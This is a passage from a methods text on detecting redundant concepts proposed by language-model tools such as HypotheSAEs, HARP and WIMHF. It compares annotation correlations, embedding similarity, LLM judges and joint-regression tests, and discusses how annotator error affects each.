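A researcher can at least check for shared error by having one model annotate both A and B, then having two models annotate one each. If the correlation is much stronger with one model, shared error is a likely reason. A few hundred texts labelled by people give a better check, since people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

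### Rare concepts

Another problem with low base rates is that the coefficient depends on very few texts. Suppose two concepts each apply to two texts out of 1,000. Phi is about 0 if they share no texts, 0.50 if they share one, and 1 if they share both. One mistaken label can therefore determine whether the pair looks unrelated or half-redundant.

The uncertainty shrinks slowly as the number of texts grows. In the running example, 171 of the 200 refusals also have B, and a 95% interval for that share runs from 80% to 90%. If only ten texts had one concept and eight of those had the other, the interval would run from 49% to 94%, which could mean anything from a loose association to a near-duplicate. Resampling the rows of the matrix many times and recomputing phi each time gives a similar interval for the coefficient, but it is unreliable when only a handful of texts have both concepts.

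Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for diseases that occur together. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* notes that rare diseases can produce very large ratios of observed to expected co-occurrence, and filters out pairs with less than one expected co-occurrence. With 1,000 texts, two equally common concepts would each need a base rate of about 3.2% to reach that threshold. The rule suits a search for surprising links, but it would remove exact duplicates of rare concepts, which a redundancy check should catch. For rare concepts, it is better to annotate more texts that are likely to have either concept. Phi from this enriched sample isn't comparable with phi from a random one, because the base rates have changed.

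Significance tests don't help much in identifying redundant concepts. They test whether phi differs from 0, and *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* gives the usual test statistic as χ² = *n*φ². On 12,000 congressional speeches, a phi of 0.03 gives a χ² of 10.8 and a *p*-value of about 0.001. In a large dataset, many pairs of concepts will be significantly correlated even though the correlation is too weak to indicate redundancy.

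### Predicting one column from all the others

Pairwise coefficients can't detect a concept that several others jointly determine. The usual remedy is to regress each column on all the rest,

*z*ⱼ = α + Σ β_k *z*_k + error, with *k* running over every concept except *j*,

and record the multiple *R*², the share of the column's variance that the others account for. The target plays no part in this regression. An *R*² near 1 means that the annotations of concept *j* are almost recoverable from the rest of the list.

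The pairwise check can miss a concept that is redundant given two others together. In the first dataset, the concept G, "neither refuses nor complies in full", correlates only weakly with A (phi = −0.07) and D (phi = −0.27), but its multiple *R*² on the two is 1 because G = 1 − A − D.

A linear regression can miss redundancy when a concept is a combination of others. F, "refuses in a short answer", is the product of A and E. In the second dataset, its phi is 0.35 with A and 0.33 with E, and regressing it on both gives an *R*² of only 0.25. Adding the product of A and E as a predictor raises *R*² to 1. With 200 concepts there are 19,900 such products, too many for an ordinary regression on a few thousand texts. A decision tree is a reasonable alternative because it can find combinations without a list of them.

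Multiple *R*² also rises with the number of predictors, even when they are unrelated to the concept. Regressing one column on 199 unrelated ones over 1,000 texts gives an *R*² of about 0.20 on average. Fitting the regression on half the texts and measuring *R*² on the other half removes most of that inflation.

Annotator error limits this measure as well. If every reliability is 0.85 and the errors are independent, one duplicate elsewhere in the list gives an *R*² of 0.72, the square of 0.85. More duplicates raise it, because their errors average out, but it can't pass 0.85, the reliability of the column being predicted. An *R*² of 0.8 can therefore mean complete redundancy. (Annotator error has further effects once the target enters the regression.)

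### Matching one list to another

Besides comparing concepts within one list, correlations can show how well one list covers another, for instance whether a proposer has recovered topics already known to be in the data. The difficulty is deciding which concept to compare with which topic.

Movva and colleagues had to match proposed concepts to reference concepts in their tests of HypotheSAEs. In the Wikipedia test, which used 11,979 articles, the reference concepts were the five most common subcategories. GPT-4o-mini annotated held-out articles for the five proposed concepts. The researchers then correlated the labels for each reference concept with the annotations for each proposed concept, and applied the Hungarian algorithm to the resulting five-by-five matrix to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.

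Picking the most correlated remaining pair each time can miss the matching with the highest total correlation. Suppose reference 1 correlates at 0.8 with concept X and 0.7 with concept Y, while reference 2 correlates at 0.7 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing reference 1 with X first leaves reference 2 with Y, for a total of 0.9. Pairing reference 1 with Y and reference 2 with X gives a total of 1.4. A computer could try all 120 matchings of five concepts, but the larger test had 15 concepts, which allow about 1.3 trillion. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all.

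Correlation decides only who is matched with whom. The score for each matched pair is F1.

| Reference category | Proposed concept | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Simpsons* episodes | "is about episodes of The Simpsons television show" | 0.92 |
| Road infrastructure in the Northeastern United States | "is about a New York State Route" | 0.71 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" | 0.52 |
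| People and groups in music | "is about a rock band or a musical act" | 0.39 |
| Battles, exercises and conflicts since 1800 | "is about a historical battle" | 0.36 |

The mean correlation is 0.58. Wikipedia's editors assigned the reference labels and a language model assigned the others, so shared error is less of a concern than usual. Ordinary error and differences in scope both lower the correlations. For example, the concept for storms is not restricted to the Atlantic.

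One-to-one matching also penalises redundancy. More than one of the five concepts from the topic model BERTopic was about state highways. Only one of these could be matched to the road category, so any others had to be matched to categories they didn't fit. BERTopic's mean F1 was 0.48.

F1 does not show which of two concepts is broader. If every article marked as a New York route belonged to the road category, an F1 of 0.71 would mean that the concept covered 55% of the category. The battle concept is instead broader than its category, since it includes battles before 1800. If it marked every article in its category, an F1 of 0.36 would mean that only 22% of the articles it marked belonged there. Reporting precision and recall separately would show this difference.

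## Similarity of the descriptions

"Refuses the request" (A) and "declines to help" (B) clearly mean the same thing, while "gives a short answer" (E) means something else. The annotations barely show this difference, because this chatbot's refusals happen to be short. Comparing the descriptions avoids this kind of coincidence because it doesn't involve the texts. A researcher can therefore do it before collecting any data, and it works as well for a concept that applies to two texts in a thousand as for a common one.

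Embedding the descriptions also costs very little. In *HypotheSAEs*, the guide to their code, Movva, Peng and colleagues put the cost of embedding 20,000 restaurant reviews at about $0.05 and that of 40,000 annotations at $3.50. At those prices, annotating 2,000 texts for each of 200 concepts would cost about $35, while embedding the 200 descriptions would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

### Embedding cosine

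Counting the words that two descriptions share can miss a similarity in meaning, as it does for A and B, which share none. It can also overstate similarity. Two concepts that HypotheSAEs found in restaurant reviews, "mentions issues with restaurant staff communication or behavior" and "mentions issues related to food safety, hygiene, or improper food handling", share three words but describe different complaints. Embedding models usually do better because they have learned which wordings tend to occur in similar contexts.

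The procedure is short.

1. Embed each description, which turns it into a list of numbers (a vector).
2. For each pair of vectors *u* and *v*, compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² × √Σ *v*ᵢ²).

3. Choose a cut-off and treat every pair above it as duplicates.
4. Keep one description from each group of duplicates.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and A were (0.8, 0.6, 0), B (0.6, 0.8, 0) and E (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the cosine, which is 0.96 for A and B, 0.48 for B and E, and 0.36 for A and E. Any cut-off between 0.48 and 0.96 would merge A and B and keep E separate.

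A cut-off can produce awkward groups because closeness is not transitive. If A and B have a cosine of 0.85, and so do B and C, the cosine of A and C can be as low as 0.45. In restaurant reviews, "food poisoning" is close to "food hygiene", and "food hygiene" is close to "unclean restaurant", but few people would call "food poisoning" and "unclean restaurant" the same complaint. A program that merges everything connected by a chain of close pairs would put all three together.

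Longer lists also tend to produce more false duplicates. A list of 200 concepts has 19,900 pairs, nearly all of them distinct. A cut-off that wrongly merges 1% of the distinct pairs would produce about 200 false duplicates, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

### Why a cut-off does not carry over

A cosine of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in every embedding model. One reason is that a model may give all its vectors a large component in common, whatever the text is about. In the example, suppose a second model arranges the descriptions exactly as the first one does but adds a fourth number, 2, to every vector. If *s* is the old cosine of two vectors of length 1 and *c* is the number added to both, the new cosine is

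(*s* + *c*²) / (1 + *c*²).

From the first model to the second, the cosine similarity of A and B rises from 0.96 to 0.99, and that of A and E from 0.36 to 0.87. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for the first model, but in the second it classifies refusals and short answers as duplicates. The equivalent cut-off for the second model would be 0.96.

This is a practical problem in vector searches. HARP, the search agent in *Retrieval is Enough*, works with vectors taken from inside a language model. Its designers subtract the average vector from every entry in the database because the shared direction would otherwise bring up generic neighbours. Before each search, they also remove the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, for a similar reason. Subtracting the average vector of many concept descriptions should make cosines from different models more comparable, but it can't remove every difference,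 since two models may also disagree about which of two pairs of descriptions is more similar.

The safest way to choose a cut-off is to label some pairs by hand. A researcher can draw about a hundred pairs from across the range of cosine similarities, mark which are duplicates, and pick the cut-off that gives an acceptable balance of missed and false duplicates. The researcher needs to repeat this when the embedding model changes, and probably also when the proposer starts writing longer or more formulaic descriptions.

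### Asking a language model

A language model can also judge directly whether the two descriptions are similar. This removes the need for a similarity cut-off but makes the result depend on the wording of the prompt.

To evaluate HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether two descriptions were similar in meaning. It could answer "yes", "related" or "no", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. They asked five times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and averaged the scores. The prompt contains seven worked examples. "German" and "Deutsch" get a "yes", while sports and a sports team recruiting new members are "related". Korean and Japanese get a "no", although an embedding model would probably place two language names fairly close together.

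Averaging the judge's answers makes the score more stable but can hide disagreement. Five answers of "related" give 0.5, and so do two of "yes", one of "related" and two of "no". In the first case, one concept is probably a subtype or near neighbour of the other, whereas in the second the judge's answers conflict, so the separate answers are worth keeping.

Movva and colleagues matched proposed concepts to known topics by correlation, then used this scale to compare them. They did not use it to find duplicates within a list. Even in this comparison, the judge was inconsistent in scoring concepts broader than the topic. "Is about hurricanes or tropical storms" scored 1.0 against a topic restricted to the Atlantic, while "is about a historical battle" scored 0.5 against one restricted to battles since 1800.

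HARP's evaluation does look for duplicates within a list. The judge, GPT-5-nano, reads a passage's concepts in order and outputs the positions of those that repeat an earlier one. Near-synonyms count as repeats, and so does any pair in which one concept entirely subsumes the other. Concepts that merely belong to the same field do not. The prompt's examples of pairs to keep include "Sheep" and "Cattle", and also "Mining" and "Coal". If *R* is the set of flagged concepts and *n* is the length of the list,

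redundancy = |*R*| / (*n* − 1).

The denominator is *n* − 1 because the first concept can't repeat an earlier one. HARP returns five concepts per passage, so an average of 0.24 means about one repeat per list. One rival method got this average on bill summaries. A flagged concept also gets no credit for being important to the passage, so a method can't raise its score by restating its best idea.

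For the running example, the two prompts suggest the answers below. The last column assumes that A comes first in the list.

| Pair | Phi | HypotheSAEs judge | HARP judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, "declines to help" | 0.85 | same (1) | B is redundant |
| A and C, "refuses to give medical advice" | 0.41 | related (0.5) | C is redundant |
| A and D, "complies in full" | −0.94 | no example of opposites | no example of opposites |
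| A and E, "gives a short answer" | 0.82 | distinct (0) | both stay |

Both judges distinguish the pair A and B from the pair A and E, which phi could not do, but they differ on C. The three-way scale records that a medical refusal is related to a refusal and leaves the researcher to decide whether they count as the same theme, while HARP's rule determines the answer. That rule suits HARP's purpose of stopping a method from filling five places with one theme, but it would poorly suit a company that wants to know how people feel about medical refusals in particular.

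The result of HARP's rule also depends on the order of the list. Suppose a list contains "refuses the request", "refuses to give medical advice" and "refuses to give legal advice". In that order, the general concept subsumes the other two, so the judge should flag two concepts out of a possible two, for a redundancy of 1. This leaves only the general concept. If the general concept comes last, the judge should flag only that one, because medical and legal refusals are distinct. The redundancy is then 0.5, and the two subtypes remain. Sorting the list from broad to narrow before judging would make the result reproducible, but it would always remove the subtypes in favor of the general concept.

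Judging 200 concepts pair by pair takes 19,900 calls, or 99,500 with five answers per pair, while a judge that reads the whole list needs only one. At the price per annotation in Movva and colleagues' guide, even 99,500 calls would cost less than $10. HARP's judge only handled lists of five, and it is unclear whether a model can keep track of 200 descriptions at once.

### Matching features from different runs

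Movva and colleagues used description similarity to choose the number of features in WIMHF's sparse autoencoder. They looked for a size with low "semantic redundancy" and many features whose descriptions had significant fidelity. They give no formula or cut-off for semantic redundancy and say only that their code computes it, which makes the results hard to interpret. For the size they chose, they report the share of features that are both well described and non-redundant as 39.3% in one passage and 56% (18.0 out of 32) in another, without explaining the difference. Different cut-offs or different definitions could produce such a gap.

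Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn quite different features, so the WIMHF team also used description similarity to check whether their method finds the same features each time. They compared two seeds on HH-RLHF, and also two embedding models, matching each feature to the one in the other run whose description had the highest cosine similarity. They concluded that the features were robust, but the evidence they present is five matched pairs for each comparison, without the cosines.

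Some of the pairs are convincing, such as "Explicitly references physical harm, punishment, or death" and "explicitly talks about harming, hurting, or causing suffering to others". Others are not, such as the match between a feature about withholding instructions for a "harmful or rude action" and "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information or concrete suggestions". Both descriptions are about not providing something concrete, but a brief answer to a harmless question would fit only the second.

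Every feature has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so having a match is not evidence of similarity. Several features in one run can also share a match in the other, which the one-to-one matching in the last section would prevent. Many features on this dataset also resemble one another. Of the five features shown from one seed, three describe similar behaviours, one each for asking for clarification instead of giving advice, questioning the user's motives instead of addressing the request, and not answering straightforwardly. The other run's "withholds substantive answers (responds vaguely or with meta questions)" would be a reasonable match for any of the three.

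A baseline would help, as another test of WIMHF shows. In the Community Alignment dataset, some people explained in writing why they chose a response. A language model judged whether each explanation matched any of the four features active for that pair of responses, and it found a match for 60.4% of the explanations. With four randomly chosen inactive features, it still found a match for 33.3%, or roughly a 10% chance per feature if matches are independent. The 60.4% is therefore much weaker evidence than it would seem alone. For features from different seeds, a comparable baseline would be the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour in a run on an unrelated dataset.

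Comparing descriptions tests the labels as well as the features. When Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the same restaurant-review feature ten times, from different example texts, one description was about disputes over billing or refunds and another was about a restaurant's attempt to respond to a complaint. Comparing those two would suggest two features where there is only one. They also note that a larger autoencoder may learn separate features for high and low prices. If the labelling model writes "mentions price" for both, the two features will look like exact duplicates.

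A researcher can compare two runs without using the labels by correlating their feature values on the same texts. If only descriptions are available, the researcher can label each feature twice and compare the two labels. The similarity between them is a ceiling for the similarity to expect across runs, much as annotating twice gives a ceiling for correlations.

### Opposites

Proposers often describe a concept by contrast, using phrases like "instead of" and "rather than". Swapping the two halves of such a description reverses its meaning. "Gives advice instead of asking questions" and "asks questions instead of giving advice" contain the same words apart from their endings, so a method that only counted word stems would give them a cosine similarity of 1. Embedding models take word order into account, but the two descriptions' vectors still tend to be close because both descriptions are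 about the same subject.

Matched pairs from Movva and colleagues give a little evidence that embeddings can distinguish opposites that share much of their wording. In their comparison of embedding models, one run produced a feature for answering with "substantive content instead of expressing confusion" and a near-opposite for expressing confusion "instead of providing a substantive answer". The other run's feature for giving a concrete answer matched the first of these, and its feature for avoiding one matched the second. These two cases show only that the opposite was less similar than the correct match. A similarity cut-off low enough to catch ordinary paraphrases might still merge the opposites.

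Whether two opposite descriptions should count as a match depends on the purpose. They should count when the goal is to find redundancy. A judge that treats "more concise" and "more verbose" as distinct because they mean different things would leave both on a list for pairwise data. But someone who matches findings across studies and overlooks the reversal would conclude that people like clarifying questions when the data show that they dislike them.

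A judge can handle this better if the question is split up. For descriptions 1 and 2, it can answer three questions:

- Must every text that fits 1 also fit 2?
- Must every text that fits 2 also fit 1?
- Could one text fit both?

Two "yes" answers to the first pair of questions indicate a paraphrase. A single "yes" indicates a subtype and shows which concept is broader, which cosine similarity can't show because it is the same in both directions. A "no" to the last question means that the concepts exclude each other. This is true of A and D, but also of Korean and Japanese, which aren't really opposites. D is nearly the negation of A because, in addition, only 20 of the 1,000 responses have neither, a fact that the descriptions don't reveal.

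### Formulaic and vague descriptions

Proposers tend to phrase their descriptions alike, partly because their prompts contain examples to imitate. Of the 15 concepts that HypotheSAEs found to be significant predictors of restaurant ratings, nine begin with "mentions". Shared openings can raise the similarity of every pair. Removing them before embedding is an easy precaution, and subtracting the average embedding from each description's embedding should have a similar effect.

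Patterns that run through the whole description are harder to remove. On headlines, HypotheSAEs found "focuses on a female subject and her personal journey" and "focuses on a male protagonist or subject". Their wording is similar and both are associated with more clicks, but they presumably apply to mostly different headlines. Merging them would lose the finding that headlines about a person of either sex tend to get more clicks.

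Vague descriptions cause a different problem, because two people, or two runs of the same annotator, can interpret them differently. For example, "mentions issues with restaurant staff communication or behavior" might or might not include a slow waiter. How similar it is to "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" depends on how the judge interprets it, and the annotator may interpret it differently.

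### Do similar descriptions get similar annotations?

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same trait because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different traits because their names differ. Comparing the wording of the questions instead of the names of the scales helps avoid both, but finding out whether people answer two questions the same way requires collecting their answers.

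The tests of HypotheSAEs offer some evidence that methods whose proposed concepts read like the right topics also tend to pick out the right articles. Movva and colleagues ran four methods on three tasks with known topics. For each of the twelve combinations, they reported the average score from the three-way judge and the average F1 between the concepts' annotations and the topic labels. The two averages correlate at 0.92.

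The agreement is weaker for single concepts. For the five Wikipedia topics in the last section, the judge's score and F1 correlate at only 0.54.

| Proposed concept | Judge's score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "is about episodes of The Simpsons television show" | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| "is about a New York State Route" | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| "is about a rock band or a musical act" | 0.5 | 0.39 |
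| "is about a historical battle" | 0.5 | 0.36 |

Five pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, and these were the best matches by annotation, so clearly unrelated pairs are missing. Still, the hurricane concept overlaps less with its category than the New York concept does with the roads of the whole Northeast, even though the hurricane descriptions match perfectly. The judge has no way to account for New York's large share of the road articles in this dataset.

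The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. On the bill summaries, the topic model BERTopic scored higher than HypotheSAEs with the judge (0.88 against 0.78) but slightly lower on F1 (0.65 against 0.67).

Even close paraphrases can get different annotations. On restaurant reviews, the rival method HypoGeniC proposed two concepts, shortened here to "expresses a willingness to return or recommend the restaurant to others" and "expresses a desire to return or recommends the place to others". Any reasonable text comparison would mark them as duplicates. Reviews with the first concept averaged 2.13 stars more than reviews without it, and the concept explained 55% of the variation in ratings, compared with 1.89 stars and 45% for the second. The annotator must have labelled some reviews differently for the two concepts, either by mistake or because wanting to return is not quite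 the same as being willing to. A researcher who merges the two because of their similar wording still needs the annotations to decide which one to keep.

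## Predictive value in a joint regression

A researcher who wants to predict which answers people choose may only need to know whether using both "refuses the request" (A) and "declines to help" (B) gives better predictions than using one, not whether they mean the same thing. The researcher fits a single regression that predicts the choices from all the concepts, then looks at what each concept contributes while the others stay in the model.

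### Measuring one concept's contribution

Suppose people choose 20% of the refusals in the running example and 60% of the other responses, and A and B are the same concept with different annotator errors. Then the 171 responses with both labels are nearly all refusals, and people choose about 20% of them. People choose about 60% of the 781 responses with neither label. The 48 responses with only one label are a mix of refusals and other responses. If half of them are refusals, people choose 40% of them.

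A linear regression on A alone gives A a coefficient of −0.37, close to the true effect of −0.40. With both concepts in the regression, each gets −0.20, because each label lowers the win rate by another 20 points. Someone who saw only one of the two −0.20 coefficients would think that refusing matters half as much as it does.

The coefficients also don't show how much worse the model would be without a concept. The likelihood-ratio test measures this by fitting the model with the concept and again without it, and computing

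LR = 2(ℓ_with − ℓ_without),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the choices people actually made. If the concept adds nothing, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For WIMHF, Movva and colleagues used this test to find preferences that differ between demographic groups, by comparing a model with one coefficient for everybody to a model in which the coefficient could vary by group.

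With enough data, even a tiny improvement passes the test. The loss in held-out prediction shows whether the improvement is large enough to matter. For a numerical target such as a star rating, the usual measure is *R*². For a yes/no target, it is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen winner than to a randomly chosen loser, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The example gives these values, ignoring sampling error:

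| Concepts in the model | *R*² | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.093 | 0.625 |
| A only | 0.086 | 0.617 |
| B only | 0.086 | 0.615 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Dropping either concept lowers *R*² by about 0.007, but dropping both lowers it by 0.093. If A and B were uncorrelated, the two separate losses would add up to the joint loss. Here they add up to only 0.014, so the two columns share nearly all their predictive information. On 1,000 responses, LR is about 8 for dropping either concept and nearly 100 for dropping both. Dropping pairs as well as single concepts therefore reveals redundancy that may not be visible in a list of coefficients, and 20 concepts give only 190 pairs to test.

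### The breadth count

To compare proposers, Movva and colleagues summarize the joint regression with one number, breadth. Each method proposes 20 concepts, GPT-4o-mini annotates held-out texts for all of them, and a single regression predicts the target from these annotations. Breadth is the number of concepts whose coefficients differ significantly from zero, with a *p*-value below 0.0025. This threshold is the usual 0.05 divided by the 20 tests (a Bonferroni correction), so a list of 20 useless concepts has at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive.

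Counting predictive concepts is useful, as well as measuring how well they predict together, because a researcher may value a concept for reasons besides prediction, such as its connection to an existing theory, and a longer list is more likely to contain such a concept. The HypotheSAEs team also say that the count rewards distinct concepts and penalises redundancy. Their later paper on WIMHF makes a weaker claim, that redundant features are less likely to remain predictive once the regression controls for each of them.

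Whether the penalty exists depends on the amount of data. A and B are one idea and should count as 1, but the breadth count for them can be 0, 1 or 2.

### With little data, twins hide each other

When two columns are nearly the same, only the few texts on which they differ can show which one deserves the credit. The variance inflation factor measures the resulting loss of precision:

VIF = 1 / (1 − *r*²),

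where *r* is the correlation between the two columns. With more than two concepts, the multiple *R*² from regressing one column on all the others replaces *r*². At *r* = 0.85, the correlation between A and B, the factor is 3.6. The coefficient's variance is 3.6 times what it would be if the columns were uncorrelated, so its standard error is 1.9 times as large. At *r* = 0.95 the factor is about 10.

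Each twin's coefficient is therefore both smaller and less certain. The table gives the expected ratio of A's coefficient to its standard error, which must exceed about 3.02 for a *p*-value below 0.0025.

| Responses | A alone | A with B in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 31 | 8.9 |

With 200 responses, A would probably be significant alone, but neither A nor B would likely be significant with both in the model. The breadth count would then be 0 for an idea that strongly affects people's choices.

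At about 1,000 responses the count would usually be 1, which looks like the right answer, although which description passes depends mostly on chance. The errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated, so when A's estimate is too large, B's tends to be too small. In another sample, the other description could easily pass instead.

The VIF helps interpret a coefficient that isn't significant. If the VIF is near 1 and the sample is large, the concept probably has little to do with the target. If it is 5 or 10, the regression may be unable to separate the concept from its neighbours.

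### With much data, both twins survive

With 10,000 responses, both A and B are clearly significant because a second noisy copy of a concept improves the predictions. The count is therefore 2.

Let *T* be a trait with variance 1, and let the target *y* equal *T* plus noise that has nothing to do with the annotator. Two columns are imperfect readings of the trait:

*X*₁ = *T* + *e*₁ and *X*₂ = *T* + *e*₂,

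where the errors are independent of each other and of everything else, and each has variance *s*. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that each column has the same covariance with the prediction as with *y*. Both columns have variance 1 + *s*, and their covariance with each other and with *y* is 1. The conditions are therefore

(1 + *s*)β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₁ + (1 + *s*)β₂ = 1.

Subtracting one from the other gives *s*(β₁ − β₂) = 0, so the coefficients are equal whenever there is any error, and

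β₁ = β₂ = 1 / (2 + *s*).

This is never zero. With more data, the standard errors shrink towards zero while the coefficients stay the same, so both copies eventually pass any significance threshold, even a Bonferroni-corrected one.

The gain comes from averaging two readings, whose errors partly cancel. One reading explains a share 1/(1 + *s*) of the variance of *T*, and two explain 2/(2 + *s*). At *s* = 0.25, the reliability (the share of a column's variance that reflects the concept) is 0.80. A second copy then raises the explained share from 0.80 to 0.89, with a coefficient of 0.44 on each copy, and a third would raise it to 0.92. At a reliability of 0.47, a second copy would raise the explained share from 0.47 to 0.64, so duplicates of badly annotated concepts look the most useful.

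The same argument works for yes/no labels, since a linear regression uses only variances and covariances. But it requires the annotator to make different mistakes on the two descriptions. If the two columns were identical, errors included, the regression could not assign them separate coefficients.

The result also weakens a check on WIMHF. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues entered the ten strongest features into a joint regression. Of the 50 features, 47 were significant, which the team treated as ensuring that they were not redundant. But in large samples, imperfect copies of one feature could all remain significant. The LMArena data, for example, came from two releases with about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering.

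### Six complaints about the staff

HypotheSAEs had 15 significant concepts for predicting star ratings on 10,000 held-out restaurant reviews, and six of them are about staff or service.

| Concept | Difference in stars | *R*² alone |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions dissatisfaction or criticism of service, staff, or management" | −2.25 | 0.61 |
| "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" | −2.40 | 0.50 |
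| "describes a specific instance of poor customer service" | −2.50 | 0.50 |
| "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior" | −2.42 | 0.46 |
| "mentions issues with restaurant staff communication or behavior" | −2.23 | 0.44 |
| "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff" | −2.37 | 0.30 |

The six values of *R*² add up to 2.81, but all 20 concepts together explain only 0.755 of the variation in ratings. These concepts must therefore explain much of the same variation, though each still adds a full point to the breadth count.

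HypoGeniC's list has the same problem. Two of its significant concepts are disappointment with "the overall dining experience" and disappointment with "the overall experience or ambiance", and each explains 67% of the variation on its own. Its two paraphrases about returning to or recommending the restaurant are both significant too.

Annotator error could produce this pattern even if all six descriptions meant the same thing. Each concept may also remain significant because it captures a slightly different complaint. A customer can criticise slow service without calling anybody rude, and "aggressive" is stronger than "unprofessional".

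A third possibility, between these two, is that the descriptions together capture the degree of dissatisfaction with staff. The annotator can only answer yes or no, but if a mild complaint fits one description and a furious one fits all six, the number of positive labels gives a rough scale of anger, which a single column can't provide. Movva and colleagues found that *R*² on these reviews fell by 0.06 when they replaced the 20 features' values with annotations, and they list the coarseness of yes/no labels as one possible reason.

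Repeated annotation can help separate these explanations. The researcher annotates "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" a second time, preferably with another model, and adds the new column to a regression that already contains the first. The resulting gain is what a pure duplicate would add. If "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior" adds no more than that, there is little reason to believe its different wording matters to the ratings. If it adds clearly more, the difference in meaning is probably real.

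### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists often argue that a new questionnaire measures something new because it predicts an outcome even after they control for an older one. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that measurement error makes many of these arguments unreliable.

In their simplest example, people buy more ice cream on hot days and more people drown in swimming pools, so the two are correlated (0.49 in a simulated set of 120 days). Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. But controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. Ice cream was a significant predictor of drowning in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

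The same thing could happen to "gives a short answer" (E) in the running example. Suppose brevity has no effect on people's choices, the annotator judges length perfectly, and A has a reliability of 0.85. Some of the refusals that the annotator missed are short, so E helps to identify them. In standard-deviation units, A's coefficient in the joint regression is 0.59 of refusing's true effect, and E's is 0.41. E would therefore look about 70% as important as A, only because short answers tend to occur alongside refusals.

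The problem derived above arises when two measures are noisy versions of one trait. If both are significant in a joint regression, researchers tend to conclude that they measure two separate traits. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this would happen. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and the trait correlates with the outcome at 0.5, both are significant more than 65% of the time with only 300 people. This probability approaches 100% as the sample grows, so following the usual advice to collect more data makes the mistake more likely.

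They also warn against choosing between two measures because one is significant and the other isn't. Even when the two are equally good, only one may be significant in more than half of samples. A researcher who wants to keep the better of two descriptions should test the difference between their coefficients.

### Allowing for annotator error

One remedy is to model the measurement error. A structural equation model treats each column as an imperfect measurement of a hidden variable and relates the hidden variables to the target. If each concept has only one column, the researcher has to supply that column's reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values to see when the conclusion changes.

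They tested the approach on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, both of which include extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, both versions of a trait often independently predicted the same behaviour, such as borrowing money or playing chess. After correction for measurement error, this almost never happened for these three traits. For agreeableness, which the questionnaires define somewhat differently, both versions independently predicted drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, well above the estimates of 0.73 and 0.79.

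For A and B, a reliability of 0.85 implies that the hidden variables correlate at 1.00, so the model can't estimate separate effects. This is the right result for duplicates. If the reliability is 0.95, the correlation is 0.89 and separate effects become possible. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the researcher knows the reliability. The correction also needs more data. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power required about 200 people when the control variable had no error, 400 when its reliability was 0.8 and 2,300 when it was 0.4.

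Another method, simulation extrapolation, adds extra noise to the annotations, records how the coefficients change, and extends the trend back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of qualitative interviews, used it on measures from language-model judges and set the noise level according to how well the annotators agreed. Some response characteristics lost significance, but relevance to the research question remained by far the most important predictor.

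These corrections assume that the errors are random, which is often wrong for language models. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates with simulated data that random error in a predictor shrinks its slope, while adding a constant to every value leaves the slope essentially unchanged. Errors that depend on the other variables are the dangerous ones. On the restaurant reviews, an annotator might mark "rude staff" whenever a review sounds furious, whatever the complaint. The column would then predict low ratings partly because it measures the general tone.

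*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports large errors of this kind, with prestige cues moving annotations by 12 to 13 points and context changes moving them by 69 to 85 points. Such errors can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse an association. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that the size and direction of the bias may differ between models, so repeating the regression with a second annotator is a sensible check.

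When the errors are systematic, a sample of human labels gives a better correction than an assumed reliability. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, that use a small human-labelled sample to correct estimates from a large machine-labelled one. Keeping the model's full probabilities instead of only its most probable answer can also make the estimates noticeably more precise.

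A simpler rule is to require a minimum effect as well as significance, and it makes more sense to set that minimum on the gain in held-out prediction than on the coefficients. For A and B that gain is only 0.007 of *R*², and the gain from annotating one concept twice is a natural choice for the minimum. At *s* = 0.25, each twin's coefficient is 0.44, more than half of the 0.80 that one would have alone, so a coefficient cut-off that removed them would also remove many useful concepts. Measurement error can also create large estimated effects. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the estimated partial correlation averaged 0.22 when the true value was 0.01.

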